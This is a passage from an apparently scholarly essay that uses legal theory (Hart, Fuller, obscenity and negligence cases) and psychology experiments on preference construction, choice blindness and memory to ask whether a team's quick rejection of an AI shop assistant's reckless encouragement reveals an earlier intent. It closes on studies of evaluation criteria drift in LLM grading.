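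Nine years after *Jacobellis*, five justices agreed on a test for obscenity in *Miller v. California* (1973). Under that test, a work is obscene only if it meets three conditions. The average person, applying contemporary community standards, must find that the work as a whole appeals to a prurient interest in sex, meaning a shameful or morbid one. The work must depict, in a "patently offensive" way, sexual conduct that state law specifically describes. And as a whole it must lack serious literary, artistic, political or scientific value.

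The requirement that state law describe the conduct works like a rule, and a cinema manager can check it before booking a film. The rest of the test leaves the jury to decide what is prurient, patently offensive or serious. In *Jenkins v. Georgia* (1974), a jury had convicted a cinema manager for showing *Carnal Knowledge*, a Hollywood film. The justices watched it and unanimously overturned the conviction. Brennan complained that nobody could be certain a work was obscene until five justices had said so. He had already concluded, in a dissent that Stewart joined, that no definition was clear enough to give people fair warning. The new test narrowed the range of verdicts a court could reach, but courts still had to watch a film to decide whether it was obscene.

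### The toy car in the park

Hart also explains why lawmakers can't avoid leaving cases open. His example is a rule that bans vehicles from a park. The people who make it have two handicaps, "relative ignorance of fact" and "relative indeterminacy of aim". They don't know every combination of circumstances that will arise, so they haven't decided what they want in all of them.

In Hart's example, lawmakers who ban vehicles from a park are thinking of cars, buses and motorcycles. Their aim is determinate to the extent that they have decided to keep these out for the sake of peace and quiet. It is unsettled for a child's electric toy car, because they haven't considered whether the park should lose a little of its peace for children's pleasure. Whoever decides that case has to compare the competing interests and choose between them. In Hart's view, that choice makes the original aim more determinate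 and also settles what "vehicle" means in this rule.

This is a version of the formation reading, and it fits B well. The team wanted customers to be happy and had pictured them asking about parcels and refunds. It had never considered how that aim applied to a customer about to risk her savings. When it did, it had to decide how far to put her financial safety ahead of her pleasure at being encouraged.

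Hart writes that lawmakers haven't settled the question of the toy car "because we have not anticipated" it, but that can't be the whole explanation. The council also hadn't anticipated makes of car that first went on sale after it passed the rule, yet the rule plainly bans them. The council had already resolved any conflict a new make of car raises, whereas the toy car creates a conflict between the park's peace and an interest the council had never weighed. The stranger's kettle is like the new make of car, because nobody had foreseen it but the refund policy had already settled any question it raised.

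The same idea explains why some conduct suits rules. Very few considerations outweigh the importance of not killing people, so lawmakers can ban killing, with exceptions such as self-defence, instead of asking everyone to show "due respect for human life". The shop could make a rule about refunds because the team would rarely want to pay for another shop's goods. It would soon regret an equally firm rule about encouraging customers, since the team often wants customers to be encouraged. Hart warns that people who insist on such rules settle future cases "in the dark".

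But Hart thinks we can identify some extreme violations of a standard from the start. If a legislature requires an industry to charge a "fair rate", one such violation is a rate so high that it holds the public to ransom for a vital service, and another is a rate so low that nobody has a reason to run the business. Either would defeat any aim anyone could have in regulating rates. Such extremes are rare, though, and the difficult cases lie between them.

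A defender of the detection reading could argue that B is one of these extremes. An assistant that insulted every customer certainly would be, because it would defeat any purpose the shop could have had for it. B is less clear, because the assistant's encouragement was meant to please the woman, as instructed, and may well have done so. B looks extreme only when we compare it with the wider standard of treating customers well, and even then small changes would make it less extreme. The friend might already own three successful restaurants, or the woman might be investing a month's pay instead of her retirement savings.

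This is consistent with the earlier calculation about outrageous outputs. A team is more likely to have ruled out such an output beforehand, but we learn this by comparing the output with the team's aims, not from how quickly the team rejected it. We also learn little from quick rejections of extreme outputs about what the team wanted in the cases between the extremes.

Hart also thinks that people can apply a rule without thinking about it. A chess player moves a bishop correctly by habit, while a baby who pushes it to the same square isn't following any rule. Unlike the baby, the player would cite the rule if someone challenged the move, would have cited it if asked beforehand, and objects when others break it. The team could do all of this for A, but for B it could cite only its general standard.

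### Whether the purpose had already decided the case

Hart first used the park example in a lecture at Harvard, published in 1958, where he argued that general words have a "core of settled meaning" surrounded by a "penumbra of debatable cases". Fuller (1958), in *Positivism and Fidelity to Law*, replied that words alone can't mark out even the core. Suppose some patriots want to mount a Second World War truck in perfect working order on a pedestal in the park. The truck is plainly a vehicle, but it is far from clear that the rule should keep it out. Fuller thinks that when a case seems easy, we can already see roughly what the rule is for. For example, a noisy car has to stay out whether the rule is meant to preserve quiet or to protect people walking there.

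Fuller's other example is a statute that fines anyone who sleeps in a railway station. At three in the morning, a passenger falls asleep sitting upright while waiting for a delayed train. Another man settles down for the night with a blanket and pillow, but an officer arrests him before he falls asleep. Fuller asks whether a judge who fined the second man and let the passenger go would be unfaithful to the law. He clearly expects the answer to be no, even though only the passenger had slept.

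If Fuller is right, lawmakers can settle a case they never imagined, because the purpose they already had determines the answer. He suggests that a case is settled in this way if it comes within the statute no matter how we state the statute's precise objective. By that test, the toy car is still unsettled. A nearly silent toy is no problem if the rule is meant to preserve quiet, but it could be one if the rule is meant for safety, since it might knock over a toddler.

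Whether B served the team's purpose is similarly unsettled. It may have done so if the team wanted happy customers because they leave good ratings, but it worked against that purpose if the team wanted customers to trust the shop for years. The team had probably never chosen between these purposes, because until then it had no reason to think they could conflict.

Fuller believed that when we test a statute against imagined cases, we partly discover its structure and partly help to create it, so he didn't think that every purpose is complete before anyone applies it. He had earlier argued, using Wittgenstein's story about teaching children to gamble, that thinking about cases can clarify what we are trying to achieve as well as how to achieve it. These views put him closer to Hart on B than their dispute would suggest.

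Schauer (2008), in *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park*, does not say whether Hart or Fuller won the debate. He thinks Fuller was wrong about language, because the truck is a good counterexample only if we already know that trucks are vehicles. If the patriots had wanted to plant a bed of poppies, nobody would have thought the rule relevant. Schauer prefers the example of the sleeping passenger, because one could argue that a truck fixed to a pedestal is no longer a vehicle, but the passenger was undeniably asleep. He also notes that Hart later conceded that a legal system could use purpose or intent, instead of language, to identify a rule's core.

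In *On the Open Texture of Law*, Schauer (2011) criticises Hart for suggesting that legal rules must always remain open to new exceptions. The people who design a legal system can choose to accept some bad results because they don't trust judges and police officers to rewrite its rules. Rules also work most of the time. Schauer gives the example of a driver who arrives with a family and a picnic, sees the "No Vehicles in the Park" sign and turns round.

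Fuller's argument supports the detection reading less than it first appears to. As Schauer notes in a footnote, Fuller uses "purpose" to mean what a reasonable person would take a reasonable law to be for, which can be very different from what the people who enacted it had in mind. We could therefore agree that B is contrary to the purpose of a shop's assistant without concluding that this team had intended to exclude it. Judges who apply the absurdity doctrine do draw a conclusion about intent when they assume that legislators meant to allow an exception.

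### Whether verdicts reveal a standard or build one

Courts have long judged negligence by one standard, that people must take reasonable care not to injure others. Hart explains that the standard is meant to prevent serious harm without demanding too great a sacrifice of other interests, and that nobody can say in advance how much sacrifice each precaution is worth. Stopping to look and listen at a crossing is usually a small burden for a driver, but the delay could kill a passenger who is bleeding to death. People therefore have to meet the standard before anyone has spelled it out, and some learn what it required only when a court finds that they fell short.

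If later courts treat these decisions as precedents, the standard gradually acquires rules. In *Baltimore & Ohio Railroad v. Goodman* (1927), a train killed a driver at a crossing with a poor view. Holmes wrote for the U.S. Supreme Court that a driver who can't otherwise be sure whether a train is dangerously near must stop and get out to look. In *Pokora v. Wabash Railway* (1934), a train hit the truck of a driver who had stopped, looked and listened without getting out. Justice Benjamin Cardozo wrote that getting out may be useless or even dangerous, because a train can arrive while the driver is returning to his seat. The Court limited the earlier decision, and Cardozo urged "caution in framing standards of behavior that amount to rules of law".

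One could say that reasonable care never required drivers to get out and that Holmes misdescribed it, or that the Court made a rule in 1927 and changed it in 1934. Hart's account of precedent fits the second description better. He grants that lawyers usually agree on what an earlier case decided, but thinks there is no uniquely correct way to state its rule. A later court can narrow the rule by adding an exception nobody had considered, or widen it by dropping a restriction.

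Some theorists reply that judges couldn't decide cases consistently without a principle to guide them. *Analogy Expertise and Experience* explains their argument with a case about an artichoke and a precedent about a Buick. They argue that a judge needs a legal principle to tell whether the artichoke is like the car in a way that matters, so the principle must come before the analogy. They may be right about the order of the reasoning, but the judge could have arrived at the principle while comparing the two, without having held it before the artichoke case came to court.

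Ronald Dworkin made a more ambitious argument, using the case of a father who tells his children to treat others fairly. The father has some examples in mind, but he doesn't mean only those. If his children later convince him that something he used to approve of is unfair, he can say that his original instruction already prohibited it. Dworkin argued that the father was appealing to the *concept* of fairness, not to his own *conception* of it, which might be mistaken.

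The team could say the same about treating customers well. This is probably the best argument that its standard excluded B before anyone saw the log, but it works only to the extent that there is a right answer about what good treatment requires. *Open Textured Terms and the Place of Discretion in Law and Ethics* (1982), a dissertation on Hart and his critics, argues that Dworkin's distinction can't eliminate judges' discretion. Similarly, the concept of good treatment may rule out cheering the woman on, but it hardly settles whether the assistant should warn her or keep out of her finances. Dworkin's argument also gives the team's reaction no special authority, because if B was excluded for being bad treatment, the team's quick rejection is an opinion about good treatment and could be wrong.

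Consistent verdicts alone can't show whether the developers already intended otherwise. Courts that follow precedent will decide later cases like earlier ones even if the first decision was a free choice. If the team rejects B on Monday, encouragement to remortgage a house on Wednesday and praise for a lottery habit on Friday, it may likewise be following a decision it made on Monday. Researchers who cite Stewart's line have found that people's criteria can shift as they grade AI outputs, and the team's may have shifted too.

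Cases that the earlier verdicts don't settle are more informative. For example, the assistant might next congratulate a customer on leaving a secure job to train as a nurse, and the team might hesitate before deciding that this is fine. If its members can point to an earlier distinction between financial gambles and changes of career, they may have had a fairly detailed standard from the start. If they have to work out why the two differ, they are narrowing their own precedent, as the Court did in *Pokora*.

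By then they may sincerely believe they had the distinction all along. Hart noticed something similar when courts take a power nobody had clearly given them. If everyone accepts the decision, people often say afterwards that the courts had always had the power. Hart thought this might be "a pious fiction" if the only evidence was that the decision had succeeded. A tenth rejection that fits with the previous nine is equally poor evidence that the team had its standard at launch.

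If the team's rejections reveal an existing standard, the team can treat an early verdict that doesn't fit as a mistake, and an engineer can try to infer the standard from a reasonable sample of verdicts. If the rejections create the standard, the early verdicts need the most thought, because later ones will follow them, and the standard may depend on which logs the team happened to read first. An engineer who trained the assistant on the first week's verdicts would then turn the team's hasty choices into policy.

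The team can hold someone responsible for B in either case. A driver can be careless in a way no court has yet considered, and a supplier who promised to build the assistant with reasonable care might have broken that promise before anyone read the log. B could therefore have been a failure as soon as the assistant produced it, even if the team had formed no intent about customers' savings.

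## Experiments on whether quick verdicts reveal earlier attitudes

Psychologists have tried to find out what attitudes people held before giving a verdict, often by asking them the same question twice and comparing the answers. These experiments measure preferences and moral opinions rather than intentions, so they are only indirect evidence about what the shop's team intended. If the team had no settled attitude to advice like output B, it could hardly have intended to exclude it. But the team might have had a settled dislike of such advice without intending anything about what its assistant should say.

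The psychologist Paul Slovic begins *The Construction of Preference* with a joke about three baseball umpires. The first calls pitches as he sees them, the second calls them as they are, and the third says, "They ain't nothing till I call them." Slovic thinks the third umpire is right about many preferences, which is the formation reading applied to what people like.

### Two bets and two ways of asking

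Slovic's main evidence comes from experiments he ran with Sarah Lichtenstein, including one on the floor of the Four Queens Casino in Las Vegas. A typical pair of bets there consisted of a fairly safe one and a long shot. The safe bet gave an 11 in 12 chance of winning 12 chips and a 1 in 12 chance of losing 24. The long shot gave a 2 in 12 chance of winning 79 chips and a 10 in 12 chance of losing 5. Each chip was worth 25 cents, and on average the bets were worth exactly the same:

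Safe bet: (11/12 × 12) − (1/12 × 24) = 11 − 2 = 9 chips

Long shot: (2/12 × 79) − (10/12 × 5) = 13.17 − 4.17 = 9 chips

Each person first chose between the bets and later named the lowest price at which they would sell each one. People chose the two bets about equally often, but about 88% put a higher price on the long shot. Even among those who had chosen the safe bet, 87% wanted more money for the long shot. Anyone who sticks to this pattern can lose money without playing either bet, because an experimenter could sell them the long shot at their own high price, let them swap it for the safe bet they prefer, buy that back at their lower price and start again.

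Economists tried hard to make these *preference reversals* disappear. David Grether and Charles Plott listed thirteen possible flaws in the research, including that the experimenters were psychologists, which might have made people behave oddly. They corrected for all thirteen and still found reversals. The reversals also persisted when others raised the stakes or put the money on a desk in front of the participants. Researchers eventually eliminated the reversals in markets where people made the same decisions repeatedly, saw the results and lost a lot of money for being inconsistent.

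In a later study, Amos Tversky, Slovic and Daniel Kahneman traced about 90% of the reversals to the difference between choosing and pricing. Most often, people priced the long shot too high. People naming a price seem to start from the amount they could win and lower it too little. When the prizes were things like cinema passes and dinners, which are harder to match to a price, reversals fell from 41% to 24%.

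The same thing happens with more serious questions. Slovic describes two road-safety programmes, one of which saved more lives but cost more for each life saved. When people chose between them, 67% picked the one that saved more lives. Other groups saw the same figures with one missing, and filled in the number that would make the programmes equally attractive. Only 4% of their answers implied a preference for that programme. Slovic suggests that people look for a good reason when they choose, and that saving lives is an excellent one.

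The shop's team might be just as inconsistent. Its members might choose a polite refusal to discuss money over B because the refusal is easier to defend, but give B the higher score if asked to rate each reply out of ten for customer service. It would then be hard to say which reply they had preferred before anyone asked.

But the casino bets were designed to be equal in value. People with no fixed preference between two equally good bets may still firmly prefer winning nine chips to losing nine. Slovic argues that people construct their preferences when the options are important, complex and perhaps unfamiliar, such as jobs, surgical treatments and environmental policies. Encouraging a customer to risk her savings is an unfamiliar case, but it may not be difficult to judge.

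Constructed preferences may also fade, as Simon, Krawczyk and colleagues (2008) concluded in *The Transience of Constructed Preferences*. If the team's objection to B came from that morning's discussion, it might be weaker a month later, unless somebody had written it into a rule.

### Dislikes that wait for their object

Consumer researcher Itamar Simonson accepts that people construct some preferences but thinks psychologists have overemphasised this. In *Will I Like A "Medium" Pillow?*, he argues that much of the evidence shows only how hard people find it to judge absolute values and trade-offs. They rely on whatever comparison is available, so changing the comparison changes their answer. *The Synthesis of Preference*, a commentary on Simonson's paper, summarises a further complaint that researchers often sacrificed realism by choosing methods likely to produce the effect.

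Simonson proposes that people also have *inherent* preferences, which the context doesn't create. A person may be receptive or unreceptive to certain features of an object before encountering it, or even before it exists. Such a preference can lie dormant and has most influence when the person experiences the object. The pillow in his title suggests an example. A shopper who sees pillows labeled "soft", "medium" and "firm" may choose medium because it is in the middle. After sleeping on it, she may know immediately that it is wrong for her, a judgment she didn't get from the label.

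This is the closest thing in the experimental literature to a standing intent. It explains how someone could reject on sight something they had never imagined, because of what was already true of them. It also fits the shop's case, where the team wrote a general instruction and first saw the details in the logs.

However, an inherent dislike doesn't do what Bratman expects of an intention. The shopper's dislike of medium pillows didn't stop her from buying one. The team could also have had a dormant dislike of reckless encouragement and still have approved a launch plan that made it likely. Such a dislike is closer to a disposition to form an intention than to an intention.

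The evidence is also limited, because Simonson argues from existing research and doesn't report a new experiment that separates the two kinds of preference. *Preference construction and preference stability* (2008), a reply to him, objects that the notion of an inherent preference is unclear. It also points out that constructed preferences can be stable. Someone could work out what they like afresh each time and keep getting the same answer, because they start from the same tastes and memories. The reply adds that context can affect how much people enjoy an experience, as well as what they predict about it. So even after a night on the pillow, the shopper's verdict might depend partly on the pillow she had before.

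### Choices people defend but did not make

If a quick verdict comes from comparing an outcome with an earlier attitude, people should notice when they get something they didn't choose. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) tested this in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*. They showed people pairs of photographs and asked which face was more attractive. Sometimes they used a magic trick to hand over the rejected photograph, then asked people why they had chosen it. According to the textbook *Thinking and Intelligence* (UCF Pressbooks), the 120 students caught only 13% of the switches immediately and mentioned about 10% more afterwards. In the other cases, they explained why they preferred a face they had just turned down. Johansson and colleagues called this *choice blindness*.

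Newer evidence suggests that many of these people weren't blind to the swaps. *Restoring sight in choice blindness* (2025) reports two experiments, with 41 and 23 participants, that used an eye tracker to measure pupil size, because pupils widen when people are surprised. In the first, people chose the more beautiful of two photographs, and the computer sometimes showed them the other one as their choice. Their pupils widened after a swap whether or not they reported it. When the researchers later asked about the swaps, some participants identified ones they hadn't reported at the time. People were more likely to catch a swap when the two pictures were easier to tell apart.

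A wider pupil shows that the person registered something about the swap, but not how clearly they were aware of it. The samples were also small, and only 11 people in the first experiment provided data on swaps they never reported, even afterwards. But other work also suggests that people can notice a swap without reporting it. *Social cues for experimenter incompetence influence choice blindness* (Marchant, Navarrete and colleagues, 2025) found in three experiments that people reported more mismatches when the experimenter seemed less reliable. In Argentina, Rieznik, Moscovich and colleagues altered people's answers to political questions (*A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions*, 2017). Participants were less confident about the altered answers even when they hadn't detected the change.

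Detection rates also vary with the material. In *Sad Facial Expressions Increase Choice Blindness*, 60 people noticed about 34% of the swaps between neutral faces but only 18% of the swaps between sad faces. The original 13% is therefore not a fixed measure of how well people know what they chose.

A preference between two similar faces is hardly a deep commitment, so a study of moral opinions is more relevant here. Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012), in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, stopped 160 people in a Swedish park and asked how far they agreed with twelve moral statements, on a scale from 1 to 9. The statements were general principles for some people and current controversies, such as government surveillance of email, for others. When participants turned back to the first page, a hidden strip of paper had come away, reversing the meaning of two statements. Someone who had strongly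 agreed that the state should be forbidden to read people's emails now appeared to have strongly agreed that it should be allowed to. The researchers asked participants to read out and explain these answers.

Participants corrected slightly less than half of the reversals, and 69% of them missed at least one. When defending their supposed opinions, 53% of participants argued at least once for the opposite of their original opinion, according to the unanimous judgment of three raters who didn't know the original answers. Participants caught more reversals when their original answer was extreme, but still missed 31% of those where they had chosen 1 or 9.

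That last figure is the hardest for the detection reading to explain, because it concerns people who had just expressed the strongest possible opinion. However, the experiment had no eye tracker, and some participants may have noticed something and gone along with it. They had also just heard the researcher repeat the false answer. Hall and colleagues resist the conclusion that so many people have no real attitudes to the main moral controversies in their country.

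Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, found an even higher rate with AI-written answers. Fifty people chose the better of two answers, as workers do when companies train AI systems on human preferences. Four times each, the next page showed them the answer they had rejected, under a heading that said they had selected it. They did not object to 91% of these swaps. One participant preferred an answer that connected the name Lucifer with the planet Venus. The next page showed an answer that called Lucifer a planet, and the participant praised its "specific and accurate information".

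Many of these preferences were probably weak already. Participants agreed with the existing labels for the same pairs only 56% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Some awareness of the swaps was shown by 40% of participants, mostly too late to affect their answers. The result fits a proposal in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) that such answers lie on a spectrum from genuine preferences to "non-attitudes", which are answers people give because they were asked, even though they have no opinion.

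In all these experiments people failed to reject something, so the experiments can't show that people who do reject an outcome had no earlier attitude to it. They mainly cast doubt on the explanations people give. A developer who fluently explains why the team always opposed replies like B may be doing what the Swedish participants did when they defended opinions they didn't hold.

Only one experiment examined mistaken rejections, reported in *The right face at the wrong place* (Vogel, Hall and colleagues, 2024). People again chose between faces, but the researchers could also interfere with the link between the action and the result, so some participants got the face they wanted through what seemed to be the wrong movement. They rejected that face with very high confidence, and their later preferences changed as well. The developer who rejected the toaster refund was also sure of herself,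 and just as mistaken. Confidence in a rejection therefore doesn't guarantee that it reflects what the person wanted a moment earlier.

### What memory does to "we never wanted that"

The team's members reject B and also make a claim about the past. Two classic experiments show how a sincere claim of that kind can be mistaken.

In 1975 Baruch Fischhoff gave people a short account of an unfamiliar event, such as the 1814 war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, and listed four ways it might have ended. He told only some readers which ending had occurred, then asked all of them to judge how likely each ending had been. Readers who didn't know the result gave a British victory about one chance in three, while those who had heard that the British won put it at more than one in two. This effect, which psychologists call *hindsight bias*, persisted when Fischhoff asked people to answer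 as they would have without knowing the result. In 2004 Rebecca Guilbault and colleagues pooled 95 studies of hindsight bias and found a moderate average effect of roughly 0.4 standard deviations.

George Goethals and Richard Reckman studied how people remember their past attitudes in 1973. They asked high-school students for their opinions on a range of issues, including whether to bus children to other schools for racial integration. Some days later, the students discussed busing in small groups. Each group included a student whom the researchers had secretly supplied with strong arguments against the others' view. Many of the others changed their minds. The researchers then asked them to recall their original answers and warned that the researchers would check.

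Students who had not taken part in a discussion remembered their original answers well. Those who had changed their minds remembered their old opinions as close to their new ones. On average, students who had originally favoured busing even recalled having opposed it. The experiment tested only teenagers on a single issue, and the persuasion was unusually strong. But the students had every reason to be accurate, so their answers are hard to explain as an attempt to save face.

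These experiments don't undermine "we never wanted that" if it means only that the team doesn't want such outputs now. But it could also mean that nobody had ever wanted them. Hindsight bias doesn't threaten that claim, but people's tendency to misremember their past attitudes does. A developer who had read a gushing reply during testing and liked it could sincerely forget having liked it once B had changed her mind.

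The claim that the team had positively wanted to prevent B is weakened most. People who came to oppose such replies only that morning could easily remember having opposed them all along, so we would expect roughly the same memory whether their opposition was old or new. Hindsight bias may then make B seem to have been foreseeable, which may lead a developer to infer that the team must have meant to rule it out.

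The team's memory may still be accurate. The students whose opinions hadn't changed remembered them correctly, and a team that had long opposed reckless encouragement would presumably do the same. But we can't tell from the memory whether this is such a team. Goethals and Reckman could check the students' memories only because they had kept the original questionnaires. The shop's best substitute is something written before the launch, which it has only for A.

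### Asking the same moral question again

If people already have an attitude, they should give the same verdict when asked the same question again. *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues, 2024) tested this by asking participants which of two imaginary patients should receive the only available kidney. Participants judged 60 pairs of patients in each of up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six of the pairs recurred, with the patients and their details reordered to make the pairs harder to recognise. The analysis included 19 people in a small first study and 52 in a larger second one.

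Three of the six recurring pairs were meant to be clear and three to be close. These are two of the pairs from the larger study:

| | Clear pair: patient A | Clear pair: patient B | Close pair: patient A | Close pair: patient B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Years of life gained | 20 | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Elderly dependants | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Years on waiting list | 5 | 5 | 5 | 3 |
| Weekly working hours afterwards | 30 | 0 | 20 | 40 |
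| Weight | Overweight | Morbidly obese | Underweight | Obese |
| Share of all choices | 99.7% | 0.3% | 52.9% | 47.1% |

For each pair, Boerstler and colleagues calculated the share of occasions on which a person picked the patient they usually picked. The average was at least 99% for all three clear pairs, but between 86% and 88% for the close ones. Someone who tossed a coin on all twenty occasions would still score about 59% on average, so the figures for the close pairs make people look more consistent than they were. Only 5 of the 52 participants were perfectly consistent on all six pairs.

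On the close pairs, people took longer over answers that went against their usual choice. For the close pair in the table, those answers took 13.7 seconds on average, compared with 9.1 seconds for the usual ones. A quick verdict is therefore somewhat more likely to be one that the person will repeat. But the medians were only 8 and 6 seconds, so the time taken over a single verdict doesn't reliably show whether it is the person's usual one. Leaving out the quickest answers also made no significant difference to overall stability.

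Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, repeated the exercise with more people. They recruited 1,410 and analysed the 404 who gave valid answers in at least three sessions. Depending on the pair, participants changed their answer 6–20% of the time on average, and did so more often when there were more trade-offs between the patients. Some people gradually relied more on the one or two facts they thought most important, while others kept changing the importance they gave to each fact. Keswani and colleagues note that the first group could have been working out what they thought or just getting tired.

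Interviews show how such a change can happen. In *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025), the interviewer asked people for their reasons, and two changed their minds about whether a patient's dependants should matter. Another had said working hours shouldn't count, but then hesitated over them while comparing two patients, because being able to work seemed to indicate a better quality of life.

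Some people also change sides on dilemmas in which someone can sacrifice one person to save several others. In earlier work by Philipp Rehren and Walter Sinnott-Armstrong, cited by Boerstler and colleagues, 8–20% of participants, depending on the dilemma, changed sides when they answered again about a week later. A third round of questions gave little sign that they had done so for good reasons. People who had switched once were more likely to switch again, and few of the changes came from people who said that reflection or discussion had changed their mind. Sinnott-Armstrong is also an author of both kidney studies, so these results come partly from the same group of researchers.

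The clear pairs provide the best experimental support for the detection reading. If people's verdicts had depended on their mood or the order of the details, they would have varied over two weeks, and they hardly did. People may have made up their minds in the first session and stuck to their decision, but that wouldn't explain why almost everyone made the same decision, so they must have brought something relevant to the first session.

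The participants presumably brought values that most people share, including that it is better to save more years of life. They had not already made a decision about these patients, whom the researchers had invented. The team probably also rejected B because of widely shared values rather than an earlier decision about it. The team would very likely reject B again next month, and so would the staff of another shop. This is evidence that the team already had an attitude that counted against B, but not that it had formed any intent about its assistant.

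### Extreme outcomes and close calls

Most of these experiments provide little evidence about an immediate rejection of something outrageous. The casino bets were equally good, the faces were often similar, and the AI answers in Wu's study were hard to rank. These cases and the close kidney pairs show that people can lack a settled preference when the options are closely matched. That doesn't justify concluding that nobody had a settled attitude to cheering on a customer who was about to gamble her retirement savings.

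The clear kidney pairs are much closer to that case, and they support the existence of an earlier attitude. The finding that people with extreme moral opinions were better at catching a reversal also supports it, but only up to a point, because they still missed 31% of reversals. Vogel's experiment is relevant to immediate rejection too, because it shows that people can be confident and wrong, but the faces were not extreme. Hindsight bias and faulty memory for attitudes are a concern however outrageous the output, since they affect what people say about the past and not the verdict itself.

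B raises a clear question, whether the assistant should have urged the woman on, and a close one, what it should have said instead. The team probably had an attitude that settled the first, but their answer to the second may well depend on who asks and which replies they compare. Their claim that "we never wanted that" is therefore more trustworthy than their claim that "we wanted it to warn her."

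None of these experiments recorded people's plans, then showed them an extreme result of their own instructions and compared their reactions with the plans. The shop's case calls for an experiment that does all three. It would need to include both people whose plans already ruled out the result and people whose plans did not. The measured rates of immediate rejection could then replace the invented ones in the earlier calculation.

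## Studies of people judging AI outputs

Long before chatbots, software engineers found that clients often can't say what they want from a program until they see one. Boehm (2000), in *Requirements that Handle IKIWISI, COTS, and Rapid Change*, shortens their usual answer, "I'll know it when I see it", to IKIWISI. The standard remedy is to build a rough prototype early and find out what the client objects to. This helps whether the client already had a preference or forms one on seeing the prototype, so its success isn't evidence for either explanation.

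In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Paul Christiano and colleagues used such reactions to train AI. They wanted a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips, but it is hard to write a formula that scores a backflip, so a person watched pairs of short clips and chose the better one each time. A program learned to predict these choices, and the robot trained on its predictions. After about 900 choices, which took less than an hour, the robot could do backflips. The person knew what a backflip was before seeing any clips, so the intent already existed, though it was hard to write down. People who grade a chatbot's answers seldom start with such a clear target.

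### Where criteria drift got its name

To check thousands of outputs automatically, developers have to state criteria that a program can apply. *Who Validates the Validators?* (Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues, 2024) presents EvalGen, a tool that helps them do this. EvalGen suggests criteria, which the developer can edit, and a language model writes several possible checks for each, either as code or as instructions to another model. Meanwhile the developer marks sample outputs good or bad, and EvalGen keeps the checks that best match those marks.

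The researchers watched nine people who had built products with language models think aloud as they used EvalGen for up to 40 minutes each. The prompt told GPT-3.5-Turbo to pick out up to three well-known people or things from each of 100 tweets and write a sentence about each, without extracting hashtags. Three participants changed the prompt, and one of them switched to a different task.

Five of the nine participants wanted to add criteria when they saw new kinds of bad output, and the same five reinterpreted criteria they already had. Shankar and colleagues called both changes *criteria drift* and described a catch-22, in which people need criteria to grade outputs but work out their criteria by grading. A sixth participant began to rethink the rule about hashtags after noticing that some outputs kept the name without the symbol, as in "Nike" for "#Nike", and said, "I think it's hard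 to know until you see it."

In the clearest example of reinterpretation, two participants had a criterion that the extracted items should be proper nouns, and at first they marked an output bad if any item wasn't. After seeing how much the outputs varied, both wanted to require only that most of the items be proper nouns.

This example doesn't fit the formation reading very well. Both participants had a definite criterion before they started, and they applied it in their early rejections. Grading changed how much they would tolerate, perhaps because they had learned what GPT-3.5-Turbo could do. With a better model, they might never have relaxed the criterion. So a person can reject an output because of an earlier criterion that they are about to give up. The new criteria are closer to the shop's output B, since people added them after seeing a fault they hadn't thought of.

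One of these two participants also twice marked an output as bad, without believing it was, to be consistent with earlier marks. Those two marks make the participant's standard look steadier than it was.

Few of the study's verdicts seem to have been immediate rejections like the shop team's. Five participants said things like "I guess" in a questioning tone as they graded, and the faults were small, such as a common noun in a list of names.

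### Whether the criteria could have come first

Shankar and colleagues concluded that it is "impossible to completely determine evaluation criteria" before people judge outputs. They don't think more time would have helped, because participants adapted their criteria to the outputs they saw, so new outputs would prompt further changes. One participant remarked that people "know a bad output when they see it", which the researchers connected to Justice Stewart's "I know it when I see it" and Gewirtz's defence of that line.

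That is a strong conclusion to draw from nine people and essentially one task. The participants had answered a public call for people interested in "who validates the validators", so they may have been unusually aware of how hard it is to state criteria. The researchers also supplied the task, and a developer who has spent months planning a product has had many more chances to form intentions about it than a participant who first saw the prompt a few minutes earlier.

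The criteria weren't entirely the participants' own either. All nine asked EvalGen at some point for suggestions, which GPT-4 wrote, so a participant who revised a suggested criterion may have been correcting GPT-4. Eight of the nine were pleasantly surprised that the suggestions reflected what they wanted. They may have recognised preferences they already had, or adopted new ones, as Ram and colleagues warn users may do.

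The study also describes *tacit* criteria, which participants held without putting them into words. One participant wanted the tool to extract "Nike" and not "Nike Shoes". In the published version, Shankar and colleagues add that another was satisfied with "Nike Shoes". Two others disagreed about "#Nike". One wanted the company's name left out if it appeared only as a hashtag, and the other wanted the name without the symbol. EvalGen gave both the same check, which looked for the "#" character, so it matched the second person's marks but not the first's.

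If the first person had held that view all along, asking "Should 'Nike' count if the tweet only says '#Nike'?" before any grading could have revealed it. The person's intent would then have been underexpressed, but it would not have drifted. Shankar and colleagues treat the disagreement as one of tacit criteria, but say it can also be seen as drift, because the person could refine the criterion only after grading several outputs. Nobody asked the question beforehand, so we can't tell from the study which it was.

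A separate test compared written criteria with verdicts. Two of the researchers marked 84 outputs from a program that extracted information from conversations between doctors and patients, and rejected 27. They gave EvalGen 16 of their marks and three criteria, covering length, required headings and personal information. The resulting checks caught only a third of the rejected outputs. For 100 product descriptions and four criteria, the checks caught 73% of the rejected outputs but also failed 39% of the good ones. Some of the mismatch between checks and verdicts must come from poor checks, since a model can implement a good criterion badly. Even so, a team's written criteria may not account for everything it rejects.

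The study does support the weaker claim that people don't normally produce a complete list of criteria before they see outputs, which is enough to justify tools that let developers revise their criteria as they go. But it doesn't show how many of those criteria were already settled, because missing a single fault makes a list incomplete. The shop's rules, for example, were incomplete even though its refund policy plainly covered the kettle.

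### Before and after seeing the outputs

Szymanski, Gebreegziabher and colleagues (2026) looked for drift more directly in *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* by having people write criteria twice. The participants were five dietitians, five maths teachers and ten people who had used such services. For each of three requests to a chatbot, such as one for advice on losing weight, they read the request and spent about ten minutes writing criteria for a good answer. They then read three models' answers and spent about fifteen minutes refining the criteria or adding to them. Five language models went through the same two stages.

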